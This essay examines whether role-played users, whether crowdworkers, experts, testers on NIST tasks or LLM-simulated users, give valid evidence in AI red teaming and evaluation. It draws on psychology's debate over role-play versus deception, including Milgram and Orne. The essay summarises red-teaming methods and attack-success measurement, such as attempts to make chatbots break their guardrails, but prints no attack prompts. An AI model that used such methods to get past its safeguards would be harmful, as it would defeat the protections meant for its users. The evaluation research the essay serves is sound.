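# How valid are role-played users in red teaming and AI evaluation?

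## What is a role-played user, and valid for what?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn patterns from very large amounts of text and use them to write replies. Developers and researchers test these systems with people in two main ways. In user testing, people try the system on everyday tasks, and researchers look at how well the system served those people. In red teaming, people try to make the system fail or cause harm in order to expose its faults.

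*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the 1960s the US military used the term "red team" for groups that modelled the Soviet Union's behaviour. A US executive order of October 2023 defined AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, in which organisers gather a group, give it access to the system, invite it to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse the results. It also notes that practitioners use the word "attack" loosely, sometimes for what a criminal would do and sometimes only for a hard stress test.

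A role-played user is a person or program that interacts with an AI system for a study while pretending to have a need, identity or intention. An organic user uses the system for their own reasons, outside any study. Developers and regulators treat results from role-played users as evidence about organic users, and how far this is justified depends on what they want to conclude.

### From crowdworkers to language models

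Some role-played users are given hardly any role. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, attack Anthropic's models, and released 38,961 of the attacks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) quotes the instruction as "make the AI behave badly". It came with no worked examples, so the workers had to decide for themselves what counted as bad behavior and how to produce it.

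An expert with a persona, meaning a description of a character to play, has much more to act. For example, a child-safety specialist might write to a companion chatbot as a lonely fourteen-year-old. The specialist knows what to look for but has to invent how the fourteen-year-old would type.

Other testers keep their own identity and receive an assigned task (a goal or scenario). The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) used such testers in a pilot evaluation of chatbots. Its "field testers" read instructions such as "Suppose you want to plan some upcoming travel" and then chatted until they felt they had the information they needed. The three scenarios covered television series, meals and travel, and before each one testers had a "Free Play" session on any topic they liked. Role-play is a matter of degree. A tester who used Free Play to learn about a hobby was barely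 acting, and one with coeliac disease who asked for a gluten-free dinner was only partly acting. NIST's glossary for the programme aptly describes field testing as taking place in "pseudo-real world conditions".

The role-player may also be a program. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write the attacks on another, because writing test cases by hand is expensive, which limits their number. An LLM-simulated user is a large language model prompted or trained to write the user's side of a conversation. Researchers now use such simulators widely to test AI agents, but *Lost in Simulation* (2026) criticizes earlier work for not checking them against real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports one such check, which compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. Feffer and colleagues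 (2026) found that instructions for red-teaming programs typically open by assigning a role ("You are x"), while instructions for people open with an objective.

### Who they are, what they are told, what is at stake

The phrase "expert red team" describes who the testers are, but not what the organisers told them to do or what they stood to gain or lose. In a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, Feffer and colleagues (2026) list expertise, instructions and incentives as separate dimensions. A test can resemble real use on one of these dimensions and differ greatly from it on the others.

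How organisers select participants determines who plays the user. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a red-teaming event at a security conference in October 2024. The organisers picked their team from the 30 highest scorers in NIST's pilot. People who are unusually good at breaking chatbots are well suited to finding weaknesses, but they are a poor sample of any company's customers.

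The same person can get different results under different instructions. NIST told its field testers to use an application to learn about a television series without reading spoilers. It told its red-teamers to "break" the application's guardrails, the rules on what it may reveal and what it must not withhold, by making it give the plot away. One person could do both jobs and produce quite different failure rates. Feffer and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect by holding the attacker fixed and varying only the text of the instructions, over 22,500 attacks on five models. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that a judge (a person or another model) counts as having produced the harmful output. The rate was higher when the instructions included examples of harm and lower when they included explicit definitions of harm. The attackers were language models, so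 the size of the effect may not carry over to people.

The stakes are the hardest of the three to reproduce. Red-teamers work for a fixed payment, for prize money or because they want to make AI safer, whereas a real fraudster can lose an account or go to prison, and a real patient can take the wrong dose. NIST's questionnaire asked field testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal or take the recommended trip, which suggests that many of them might do neither.

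People who imagine a situation can choose differently from people who believe they are in it. *The Art of Experimentation in the Laboratory and Online* (Wilson, Westgate and Aronson, 2025) describes a 2018 experiment in which participants had 20 seconds to choose between letting five mice receive a painful shock and pressing a button to shock one mouse instead. The participants believed the shocks were real, though no mouse received one. Of these participants, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of people who only read a description of the situation said they would.

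### Kinds of validity and realism

Wilson and colleagues separate several concepts that critics tend to treat as one when they call a study artificial. External validity is how far a finding from one setting and one group of participants holds for other times, places and people. Construct validity is how well a study's manipulations and measures represent the concepts the researchers intend.

NIST's spoiler task raises a problem of construct validity. The instructions describe the task as a stand-in for private, proprietary and dangerous information. A chatbot that gives away the ending of a series may or may not give away a home address, and more lifelike testers would not show whether it does. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer case, a published set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts that included a request for tips on using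 adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts listed under political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

Holleman, Hooge and colleagues (2020), in *The 'Real-World Approach' and Its Problems*, trace the term "ecological validity" to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who used it for the correlation between a cue that reaches the senses and the object that the cue indicates. Later writers stretched it to cover almost any resemblance between an experiment and life. Holleman and colleagues would rather have researchers name the particular setting they care about. Following that advice, this report uses "ecological validity" to mean how far the conditions and behaviour in a test match those in the setting that the test represents. A test therefore has ecological validity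 only for a particular setting, not in general. It may match a commuter's question about train times but be nothing like a blackmailer's request for a letter.

Brunswik's remedy, which he called representative design, was for researchers who want a general result to sample situations as carefully as they sample people. *Keep it real* recounts his charge that psychologists keep a "double standard" because they draw participants from a population but pick tasks by hand. The same charge applies to any AI study that recruits a careful cross-section of adults but gives them all the same three tasks.

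Resemblance takes more than one form. In 1968 Elliot Aronson and J. Merrill Carlsmith distinguished mundane realism, the extent to which events in a study are like events in ordinary life, from experimental realism, the extent to which the situation absorbs participants and makes them take it seriously. Some reference works blur the terms; for example, the encyclopedia entry *Realism, Experimental* treats mundane realism and ecological validity as the same thing. A study can easily have one kind of realism without the other. In the Cyberball experiments, a participant plays catch on a screen with two strangers who soon stop throwing the ball back. This rarely happens in daily life, but most people find it very unpleasant. Similarly, a red-teamer competing for prize money at a live contest is absorbed in something that customers rarely do. When a tester asks for a recipe on an ordinary screen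 but has no interest in using it, the test has mundane realism but little experimental realism.

Wilson and colleagues consider mundane realism the least important kind and psychological realism, a later addition, the most important. Psychological realism is the extent to which the same mental processes occur in the study as in life. This standard is hard to meet with role-played users, because a study can copy the screen, the wording of the task and the time of day, and still lack the worry that makes a sick person leave out a symptom. A study also adds cues about what the researchers hope to see (demand characteristics), which can change behaviour by themselves.

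### Four claims a test may support

How much of this likeness a test needs depends on the claim. People use role-played tests to support at least four:

- This failure can happen.
- These are the kinds of failure that exist.
- This failure happens this often.
- System A is safer than system B.

Role-played users need the least realism when the claim is only that a failure can happen. The psychologist Douglas Mook argued in 1983 that some experiments are valuable because they show "what can happen", even if they reveal little about "what does happen" in daily life. The standard example is Stanley Milgram's obedience studies, in which ordinary people gave a stranger what they believed were severe electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. Chouldechova and colleagues likewise describe some red teaming as an "existence proof". If a bored crowdworker gets a chatbot to explain how to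 make a poison, that shows the chatbot can do it, whatever the worker's motives. But the tester does have to reach the failure by a route that is open to real users. Feffer and colleagues (2024) note that expert teams sometimes work on versions of a model without its safety guardrails, and a failure there does not prove that the product on sale can fail in the same way.

Red teaming can prove that a failure exists, but it cannot rule one out. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from a security company's research lab, Kaur (2026) calculates that a model that fails once in 1,000 tries would still pass all 520 independent tests 59% of the time.

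To find each kind of failure, testers must between them reach the situations in which it arises, though the mix of testers doesn't have to match the mix of real users. Role-played users tend to cluster around the same situations. Feffer and colleagues (2024) found that crowdworkers with limited time kept returning to topics where harmful output was easy to get, so harder topics could go untested. Instructions narrow the search further, because people seldom look for a harm that nobody mentioned. An hour of acting may also miss failures that appear only when a user is truly frightened or has come to rely on the system over months.

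A claim about prevalence, meaning how often a failure occurs in actual use, has the strictest requirements. The test conversations must occur in the same proportions as real ones, and the testers must behave in them as organic users do. In Kaur's formal version, a clean result on prompts from one distribution puts a limit on the failure rate for that distribution, but not on the rate in deployment unless the evaluator adds an assumption that links the two. Kaur also compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of text similarity, the test prompts scored about 0.18 with one another and about 0.06 with the real queries. The comparison covers only ordinary traffic. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks, so the similarity between test attacks and real ones remains unmeasured.

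An error that inflates two systems' scores equally doesn't change their ranking, but errors are often unequal. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which two systems each give in to exactly half of all attacks, and a judge marks 80% of each system's answers correctly. The expected measured attack success rates are still 0.46 and 0.60, because the judge catches 76% of the first system's real failures and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless answers, compared with 90% and 30% for the second. Differences in testers' persistence also distort comparisons. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so scores from persistent testers and from testers who tried once don't measure the same thing.

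Very strong attackers can make a test uninformative. Kaur points out that if a red team would break an acceptable system as often as a dangerous one, its success rate, however high, is no evidence of which kind it is testing.

### The mix gap and the conduct gap

For claims about prevalence, a little algebra shows where the error comes from. Suppose each conversation belongs to one type k. Let p_k be the share of type k in real use and q_k its share in the test. Within type k, let h_k be the system's failure rate with organic users and r_k its failure rate with role-played users. The real failure rate is then Σ p_k h_k, and the test failure rate is Σ q_k r_k.

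Now add and subtract Σ q_k h_k, the rate that organic users would produce if they turned up in the test's proportions:

test rate − real rate = Σ (q_k − p_k) h_k + Σ q_k (r_k − h_k)

The first sum is the mix gap, the error from testing conversation types in different proportions from real use. The second is the conduct gap, the error from role-played users acting differently from organic users within the same type of conversation.

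Take some invented numbers.

| Conversation type | Real share (p) | Test share (q) | Real failure rate (h) | Role-played failure rate (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99% | 0% | 0.1% | not tested |
| Hostile | 1% | 100% | 10% | 20% |

The real failure rate is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 10%, or 0.199%. The test, which uses only hostile role-players, gives 20%, about a hundred times as much. If all organic users were hostile too, their failure rate would be 10%. So 9.8 points of the 19.8-point difference come from the mix of users, and 10 come from role-players behaving differently from organic hostile users. Better acting could remove only the 10 points.

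The two gaps can also cancel out. Suppose 2% of a test's conversations are hostile, twice the real share, but its role-played attackers make half-hearted attempts and succeed only 5.05% of the time, about half as often as real ones. Ordinary conversations fail 0.1% of the time, as they do in real use. The test's overall failure rate is then 0.199%, exactly the real rate, despite both errors. Agreement between the two overall rates is therefore weak evidence that role-played users behave like real ones.

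The mix of ordinary and hostile conversations can by itself reverse the ranking of two systems. For example, if system B fails in 0.3% of ordinary conversations and 5% of hostile ones, a red team whose members behave exactly like real attackers will find that it fails half as often as system A, the one in the table. But in actual use B fails more often, in 0.347% of conversations against 0.199% for A. Which system is better depends on how much worse a hostile failure is than an ordinary one, which neither rate measures.

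Whether a difference counts as mix or conduct depends on how finely the evaluator sorts the conversations. Suppose role-played attackers persist for twenty messages and real ones give up after three. If "hostile" is a single type, that is a difference in conduct. If the evaluator splits the type into short and long attacks, much of the difference becomes mix. The distinction matters because an evaluator who knows the real share of each type can correct for mix by reweighting the test results, provided the test included every type. Reweighting does not change the conduct gap, which only a comparison with organic users can measure.

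## What did psychologists learn when subjects role-played instead of being deceived?

Social psychologists spent much of the late 1960s and the 1970s comparing people who acted out a situation with people who believed it was real, because many of them wanted to stop lying to their subjects. Hertwig and Ortmann's *Deception in Experiments* reports that 85% of the articles in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 1965 involved deception. A student might sign up for a study of perception that was really about conformity, in which the other students were confederates secretly working for the experimenter. The proposed alternative was to tell the student all this beforehand and ask them to behave as if they didn't know.

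### Kelman's proposal and Freedman's reply

Kelman (1967), in *Human use of human subjects*, argued that deception showed subjects too little respect and would damage later research, because people who expect tricks stop trusting the experimenter. In his words, "the more research we do, the more difficult and questionable it becomes". He suggested role-playing as a substitute because it relies on subjects' wish to help instead of bypassing it. He did not call for a ban on deception, and thought that many important problems probably could not yet be studied without it.

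The evidence on distrust is mixed. The psychologist Larry Christensen concluded in a 1988 review that subjects don't seem to mind being misled. Hertwig and Ortmann point out that he left out his own experiments from a decade earlier, in which people who knew they had been manipulated in one study tried to resist manipulation in the next. But problems with deception wouldn't show that role-playing works well.

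Researchers who kept using deception had two main reasons. It let them stage events that psychologists rarely get to observe, such as a stranger having a seizure, and it let them catch people off guard. The second reason directly challenges role-playing, because someone who knows that a study measures how easily people give in to a group will probably try not to give in.

In a 1969 reply subtitled "Psychology by consensus", the psychologist Jonathan Freedman argued that role-playing collects people's guesses about what they would do, not their behaviour. He said that relying on these guesses was a return to "prescientific days when intuition and consensus took the place of data". Milgram's obedience studies, in which volunteers gave fake electric shocks they believed were real, support him. *A Role-Playing Simulation of Obedience* (Geller, 1975), a dissertation that mostly defends role-playing,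 acknowledges that Yale students and psychiatrists failed to predict Milgram's results.

How accurately people predict behaviour can depend on whose behaviour they are predicting. *Effectiveness of a Typical-Person Heuristic for the Prediction of Conformity Behavior* (Sakai, 2012) used a film of an experiment modelled on Solomon Asch's, in which a participant judges the lengths of lines after hearing confederates agree on a wrong answer. The real participants had gone along with the group on 38.2% of the critical trials. Sakai explained the trick to students and showed them the film, shot from the real participant's seat. The 48 students who answered as if they were the participant erred on 12.7% of trials. Another 48 answered as they thought a typical student at their university would, and they erred on 38.2%, the same rate as the real participants.

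Sakai suggests that the role-players didn't want to look like conformists. The predictors matched the real participants' average number of errors, but their error counts varied less, with a standard deviation of 2.79 against 4.15. Imagined typical students vary less than actual students. Without the original experiment, nobody could have known whether the role-players or the predictors were more accurate.

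Arthur Miller reviewed the early role-playing experiments in 1972 and wrote that "the prospects for role playing as an alternative to deception are very poor". He objected partly because the results were inconsistent and partly on logical grounds, since two groups can do the same thing for different reasons. Two men may produce the same data by pressing the last switch on Milgram's shock machine, one because he is afraid to defy the experimenter and the other because he knows that the machine is a prop.

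### The same experiment run both ways

Martin Greenberg carried out the first important test in 1967. Stanley Schachter had reported in 1959 that anxiety makes people want company, especially firstborn and only children. Greenberg sat students at classroom desks, showed them a shock generator and asked them to pretend they were about to take part in an experiment. His attempt to create high or low anxiety had no effect on them. Schachter's pattern appeared only when Greenberg sorted the students by the anxiety they reported afterwards.

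This result is much weaker than Schachter's, because sorting people afterwards loses the benefit of random assignment. Students who report a lot of anxiety may be the kind who like company anyway. Miller suspected that the reported anxiety was real rather than acted, in which case the part of the study that worked was not role-play. Geller thought this unlikely, because a classroom gave students little to be anxious about.

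Role-playing did somewhat better in experiments on conformity. Willis and Willis (1970) used "prebriefed" role-players, who knew about the confederates and that their own behaviour was under study. Like deceived subjects, they conformed more to people who seemed good at the task. Willis and Willis also expected the others' competence to matter more when subjects approached the task as a source of information than when they approached it as a matter of social influence. The role-players did not show this interaction.

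Horowitz and Rothschild (1970) added a "forewarned" group, whose members knew only that the experimenter would mislead them about something. This group behaved like the deceived subjects, but the prebriefed group did not. The result is weak support for replacing deception with role-playing, because the experimenters still deceived the forewarned subjects.

Two years later Wahl repeated the Willis study and got a better result for role-playing. Like deceived subjects, both prebriefed and forewarned subjects conformed more when they approached the task as information processing. The prebriefed subjects were also the most suspicious, even though the experimenter had told them the most; by then students had good reason to doubt psychologists who claimed to be telling them everything.

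Holmes and Bennett (1974) measured both self-reported anxiety and the physiological changes that go with it. Their role-players could imitate the self-reports but not the physiological changes.

The record is too uneven to support a general rule that role-players reproduce simple effects but miss interactions and bodily arousal. The effect that Greenberg failed to reproduce was simple, and Wahl found an effect that Willis and Willis had missed. Interactions are also harder to detect in any experiment. In a balanced two-by-two design, an interaction measured as the difference between two differences has twice the standard error of a main effect, so a small study can miss it whether or not the subjects are role-playing. The finding on arousal also has exceptions, mostly from studies that gave people more to react to.

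### Imagining and acting

Kelman (1972), defending role-playing in *The Rights of the Subject in Social Research*, objected that Freedman had equated all role-playing with one limited type, in which the subject plays a subject in a deception experiment. Kelman thought other types, such as simulations of political decision-making, could be more spontaneous and involving than a deception experiment. Freedman had admitted that he knew of no study in which informed subjects went through a whole experiment with props and confederates.

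Don Mixon distinguished non-active from active role-playing, and most later writers used his distinction. In non-active role-playing, a person hears a description of a situation and says what they or someone else would do. In active role-playing, the person takes part in the scene and behaves as if it were real. Mixon showed that non-active role-playing can be unreliable. By changing the description of Milgram's experiment, he got people to predict anything from 0% to 90% obedience. He thought earlier forecasters had failed to predict Milgram's results because the descriptions they were given left out information that Milgram's subjects had.

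In Mixon's active version, published in 1972, six of ten men continued to the highest shock, compared with 65% of Milgram's subjects in the standard condition. The shock generator was a diagram on paper, and Mixon read out the lines of both the experimenter and the victim. Even so, some role-players trembled, gasped or laughed nervously. Ten men are too few to show that the obedience rates match, because six out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Obedience in Mixon's other groups, also of ten, ranged from 40% for graduate students who knew Milgram's work to 100% for women with a female experimenter.

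Forward, Canter and Kirsch defended "role-enactment" in the *American Psychologist* in 1976. They agreed with critics that merely imagining a situation was a poor substitute for an experiment. Supporters of role-enactment could also point to the Stanford prison study of the early 1970s, in which volunteers played guards and prisoners. Participants became so distressed that Philip Zimbardo's team stopped it after six days instead of the planned fourteen.

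Movahedi (1977), in *Role Playing*, argued that intense acting does not make an experiment valid. He accepted that acting can be intense, as when people in psychodrama scream and cry. But an experiment tests a theory only if it creates the conditions that the theory concerns, and intense reactions can have other causes. He asked how Mixon could know that his six men were obeying him rather than playing an actor who has received instructions. Milgram had a similar problem, since his subjects may have been playing the part of a good subject. Both researchers saw people pressing levers, or pretending to, and interpreted this as obedience. But Milgram had at least tried to establish real authority, while Mixon had to assume that pretend authority works the same way.

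Movahedi also objected to the word "role". A police officer's conduct develops through daily dealings with colleagues, supervisors, prosecutors, the mayor and people who may turn violent. A volunteer who plays an officer for an afternoon has no such dealings and falls back on the popular image of the police. Movahedi applied the same point to Greenberg's study. If Greenberg had told random students to act like firstborn children, they could at best have acted out a stereotype, and the result would have had little bearing on Schachter's theory.

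This objection is strongest where behaviour depends on a person's history or on relationships that researchers cannot recreate in a study. It is weaker when people play themselves in a twenty-minute laboratory scene, as they did in the best role-played version of Milgram's experiment.

### Role-played obedience

Milgram's study made a good test case because few people could guess its result and because the main measure, the last switch a person pressed, was easy to compare. O'Leary and colleagues (1970) had students read extracts from Milgram's own account of the method and then go through the procedure. Seventy per cent pressed every switch. When the students rated the pain of the last shocks as if the shocks were real, their ratings almost matched those of Milgram's subjects, but out of role they rated the pain near zero. Some students showed no nervousness, which suggests that those who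 pressed every switch did not all have the same experience.

Geller ran a more demanding test. Milgram chaired his dissertation committee and lent him the original equipment. Geller recruited men through New York newspapers, and the main analysis covered 91 who did not know Milgram's study. A "project director", who played no role, explained that the shocks were fake, and the confederate told each man that the screams would be fake too. A different person then played the experimenter, and from that point everyone stayed in character.

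The volunteer read out word pairs and gave a shock for each wrong answer, rising in steps of 15 volts from 15 to 450. The learner (the confederate) protested strongly at 150 volts, refused to answer at 300 and fell silent after 330. Geller used three of Milgram's conditions. In the baseline, the experimenter stayed in the room. In the second, he left and gave orders by telephone. In the third, the learner agreed to take part only if he could stop when he wished, and the experimenter then ignored the agreement. A man who pressed every switch simply because it was harmless would do so in all three conditions, so matching the differences between them is harder than matching a single rate.

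The table gives the percentage of subjects who went on to 450 volts. Its last three columns divide Geller's role-players into thirds by how involved they seemed to two judges.

| Condition | Milgram's subjects | All role-players | Most involved | Somewhat involved | Least involved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65 | 52 | 50 | 30 | 70 |
| Experimenter absent | 22.5 | 33 | 22 | 30 | 56 |
| Broken agreement | 40 | 50 | 40 | 44 | 70 |

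Geller found no significant difference in obedience between the role-players as a group and Milgram's subjects in any condition, but this is weak evidence that they behaved alike. With 31 role-players and 40 deceived subjects, the baseline results are compatible with role-players obeying anything from 36 percentage points less often to 10 points more often. Removing the experimenter cut obedience by 42.5 points among Milgram's subjects but by only 18 points among the role-players. Chance could explain that difference, but the study was too small to show that role-playing reproduced the effect.

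Geller's explanation was that only some of the men had managed to forget they were acting. The judges watched videotapes and scored each man on his posture, his voice and how seriously he treated the procedure. One highly involved man touched the switches as briefly as he could, stressed the right answers to help the learner, and refused to go on after the learner stopped answering. One of the least involved men told the learner to "shut up", laughed after some of the screams and later said they were not very convincing.

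The most involved third came close to Milgram's figures in two conditions and within 15 points in the other. This is the best result for role-playing in the dispute, but it is fragile because each third contained only nine or ten men. Geller noted that, with groups this small, two rates would have to be more than 45 points apart to differ significantly. The middle third also fits his theory poorly, since its baseline rate of 30% was lower than that of either the more or the less involved men. He conceded that this group's behaviour was not easy to explain.

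It is also unclear what the judges were measuring. They agreed closely with each other, but in two of the three conditions their scores had almost no correlation with the men's own reports of involvement. The judges looked for signs of emotion, and a man who is upset is probably more likely to stop. Choosing the men with the highest scores would then lower the obedience rate whether or not those men had forgotten that they were acting. Geller found that the judges were not just reacting to a man's decision to stop, because across all conditions the men who later refused already had higher scores in the first three minutes. But those early scores may still reflect distress that makes refusal more likely, rather than belief in the role-play.

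Some of the men were not fully role-playing either. During the session, 19% of them believed the shocks were real or were unsure, compared with 27% in the baseline condition. The screams and the original machine made the scene more convincing, but also a little more like deception.

Afterwards Geller asked the men how they would have behaved if they had believed in the shocks. Of the 40 who had obeyed to the end, 19 said "not at all the same" and only two said "exactly the same". Freedman warned against this kind of guess about oneself, so the answers may be less damaging than they look. In a separate group of eleven men who knew about Milgram's research, four obeyed to the end and two refused to give a single shock. People who know an experiment's results may act on that knowledge, and many people have since heard of Milgram's experiment.

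### A victim everyone knew was virtual

In *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) replaced the human learner with a computer-generated character in an immersive virtual environment to test how far people would respond to it as if it were real. *Virtual Reality for Research in Social Neuroscience* reports that 23 of the 34 participants saw and heard the learner throughout. The other 11 met the learner first, then a curtain came down and they communicated with it only by text.

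All 11 people in the text group gave every shock, while six of the other 23 stopped early. *Is it the real deal?* reports that participants behaved and reacted physiologically as if the situation were real, even though they knew it was not. A screaming figure can therefore cause bodily stress even in people who don't believe it is real, which may be why role-players in staged scenes showed more agitation than those who mostly filled in forms.

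The difference between the two groups may be due to chance. If the curtain had made no difference, all six dropouts would still have been in the larger group about 8% of the time. Participants who were as stressed as Milgram's may also have made decisions differently, because someone can feel sick at the sound of screams while knowing that the next switch will hurt nobody. So we can't tell whether the 17 people who carried on after seeing and hearing the learner were obedient in Milgram's sense. Slater and colleagues were not trying to measure obedience, and their results are better evidence about emotional response than about what people would do to a real victim.

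### The problem of the missing comparison

Psychologists wanted role-playing for experiments that they could not, or should not, run with deception. But all these tests check role-playing by comparing it with a deception experiment, so they can't be done in the cases where role-playing is most needed. Geller could say that his most involved men resembled Milgram's subjects only because Milgram had deceived people first.

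Psychologists could test role-playing where a comparison with deception is available, then trust it in similar cases. Freedman argued that even a realistic role-played study would have little value until psychologists had a sound theory of when the two methods agree. Geller called this short-sighted, and he was right that the comparisons were worth making, since nobody could build such a theory without them. But Freedman was right that psychologists still lacked that theory. Milgram ran 23 versions of his experiment, and obedience ranged from 0% to 92.5%, according to Social Science Space's *Research Ethics* (2014). When differences in script and setting can change behaviour that much, a match between the two methods in one version is weak evidence of a match in another.

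Another answer is that deception is the wrong standard. A deception experiment is also a simulation, in which the experimenter does the acting, and some psychologists argued that both methods should be judged against behavior outside the laboratory. This is fair, but hardly anyone has the data to do it. Geller compared Milgram's subjects with American soldiers at My Lai, the Vietnamese village where US troops killed hundreds of civilians in 1968. The comparison may show that this kind of obedience occurs in real life, but it gives no rate to check 65% or 52% against.

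A third possibility is to look for a sign in the performance that a role-player is behaving authentically. Geller hoped that involvement would be that sign. But his evidence that the judges had identified the authentic role-players was partly that those men behaved like Milgram's subjects, so he still relied on a deception experiment. Such a sign would become useful only after it had identified accurate role-players in several different experiments and then predicted the result of one that nobody had yet run with deception.

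Despite the tone of their dispute, by the late 1970s neither side thought that asking people to imagine a situation could replace an experiment. Kelman had accepted in 1972 that methods that depend on subjects' knowing cooperation do not suit behaviour that disappears when people know they are being watched. Even Geller concluded that role-playing could supplement deception but not replace it. Psychologists kept using deception, but less often. In the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, the share of articles involving it fell from 73% in 1978 to about 30% in 1989, though Hertwig and Ortmann still found it in 63 of the 117 studies published in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in 2002.

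Psychologists did not settle whether a fully staged role-play can be trusted when there is no deceived group to compare it with. Movahedi doubted that more experiments comparing the two methods would settle the question on their own, and wanted researchers to justify role-playing separately for each problem. This is easy for a study of disgust, because people who imagine something disgusting can feel real disgust, and may even vomit. Role-playing is harder to justify in a study of whether people would harm a stranger under orders, because a role-player who knows that the stranger is safe does not face that choice.

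## How much do people change because they know what a study wants?

Critics of role-playing worried about what people do once they know the purpose of an experiment. Martin Orne, a psychiatrist who studied hypnosis, argued in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment* (1962) that participants try to work out the purpose whether or not anyone tells them. He thought they then tend to help the experimenter get the hoped-for result, often without realising it. He called the cues that reveal the purpose "demand characteristics". They include campus gossip, the recruitment notice, the experimenter's manner and the procedure itself. For example, a student who takes the same test before and after a treatment knows that the experimenter expects the score to change.

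Orne asked some acquaintances for a favour and others to take part in a short experiment. When they agreed, he told them to do five push-ups. Those doing a favour typically asked "Why?", while those in the experiment typically asked "Where?"

He had been looking for a task that people would refuse when awake, to test whether hypnosis would make them do it, but he couldn't find one. In one attempt, the experimenter gave people about 2,000 sheets of random digits, with 224 additions to do on each, took away their watches and told them he would return eventually. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. In a harsher version, a card told people to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and start on the next one. They still carried on for several hours, and afterwards said it must have been an endurance test or something similar.

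Each of these groups had only three or four people, and the results show obedience to instructions more than a wish to confirm a hypothesis. Orne's "panic button" study with Karl Scheibe is better evidence of such a wish. Psychologists had reported dramatic effects from depriving people of sights and sounds. Orne and Scheibe left people for four hours in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, iced water and a sandwich. They gave one group the trappings of a deprivation experiment, including a red panic button. They gave ten others no button and told them they were only control subjects. Although neither group was deprived of much, the groups differed in the direction Orne and Scheibe had predicted on 13 of 14 measures, and six of those differences were significant at the lenient 10% level.

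### The snake and the acid

Two earlier researchers had reported that hypnotised people would reach for a dangerous snake or throw acid at an assistant, while people who were awake recoiled. In *Social control in the psychological experiment*, Orne and Evans (1965) repeated the procedure and added a group who only pretended to be hypnotised.

Evans selected six students who went into deep hypnosis easily and six who had not responded to it in at least two sessions. He asked the unresponsive students to fool an experienced hypnotist. They had each watched a good subject under hypnosis, but Evans did not tell them what the tasks would be. Orne, who played the hypnotist, did not know which students were faking, so he could not treat them differently.

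Each student sat in front of a box with a window and took out some harmless objects, a lizard and a harmless snake. Three more alarming tasks followed:

1. An assistant put a venomous red-bellied black snake in the box, and Orne told the student to pick it up. The experimenters had silently lowered a sheet of glass across the window, so the student's hand hit the glass.
2. Orne poured fuming nitric acid into a beaker and let the student watch it dissolve a halfpenny for about a minute. He then told the student to take the coin out with a bare hand and plunge both into soapy water.
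3. While Orne washed the student's hand, the experimenters swapped the acid for a harmless liquid of the same colour. Orne told the student to throw it in the assistant's face.

Orne and Evans also tested people who were awake and not pretending, and varied whether Orne's manner suggested that he expected them to comply.

| Group | What Orne's manner conveyed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Six hypnotised students | He expected compliance | Five did all three tasks; the sixth was too upset by the lizard to go on |
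| Six students faking hypnosis | He expected compliance | All six did all three tasks |
| Six students awake | He expected compliance | Five did both acid tasks, but two of those five refused the snake |
| Six other students awake | He expected refusal | Three reached for the snake; one did the acid tasks |
| Five of the hypnotised students, awake the next day | He did not necessarily expect compliance | Two reached for the snake and threw the acid; one other took the coin |
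| University colleagues, outside a formal experiment | He expected refusal | All refused even to take the coin |

The earlier researchers had put much more pressure to comply on hypnotised people than on the waking people they were compared with. Once Orne and Evans treated everyone alike, most of the difference disappeared. They concluded that the experimenter could practically choose the result in advance by subtly conveying what he expected. That is a strong conclusion to draw from groups of six, and Orne also pressed people harder when he expected them to comply, so the comparison can't separate the effect of his unspoken expectation from the effect of open persuasion.

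Nearly everyone who complied said afterwards that they had felt safe, because responsible scientists would not let anyone get hurt. Some thought the snake had no venom left, and one thought the assistant was an illusion made with mirrors. Those guesses were wrong, but the participants were right that someone had taken precautions, so the experiment could not show what they would do in real danger.

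### What can people who fake an effect prove?

In *Demand characteristics and the concept of quasi-controls*, Orne (1969) gave the name "quasi-control" to groups like the students who faked hypnosis. Their task is to work out from the cues how a treated person would behave, whereas an ordinary control group has the same experience as the experimental group, minus the treatment. Orne also used the term for two simpler methods. Researchers can interview participants afterwards about what they thought the study was for, or they can run a "non-experiment", in which people see the equipment, hear the instructions and then respond as if they had been through the procedure.

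The interviews are less reliable than they sound, because of what Orne called a "pact of ignorance". If a participant admits to having guessed the study's purpose, their time may have been wasted and the experimenter will have to find a replacement, so neither wants to pursue the question very far.

When fakers and treated people behave alike, the cues alone were enough to produce the behaviour, and the experiment has not shown that the treatment did anything. But the match doesn't prove that the treated people were responding to the cues. The hypnotised students in Sydney may have felt a real compulsion while the fakers guessed well. Orne insisted that a quasi-control tests an experiment's design and can never establish what caused the result. A difference between the groups is more informative because it suggests that the treatment had an effect the fakers could not guess, although they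 may also have been poor actors.

Orne argued that if role-players behaved like deceived subjects, the deceived subjects could have guessed what to do, which cast doubt on the original experiment. Supporters of role-playing had treated such a match as a success for their method. Orne cited work by Daryl Bem, who in 1967 described some well-known experiments on attitude change to people who had not taken part. Their answers closely resembled the original results, even though psychologists had admired those experiments because common sense supposedly could not predict the results. Orne also thought it dangerous to substitute role-playing for deception, as Kelman had suggested, and then draw conclusions about real life.

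### Helpful, faithful, anxious or contrary

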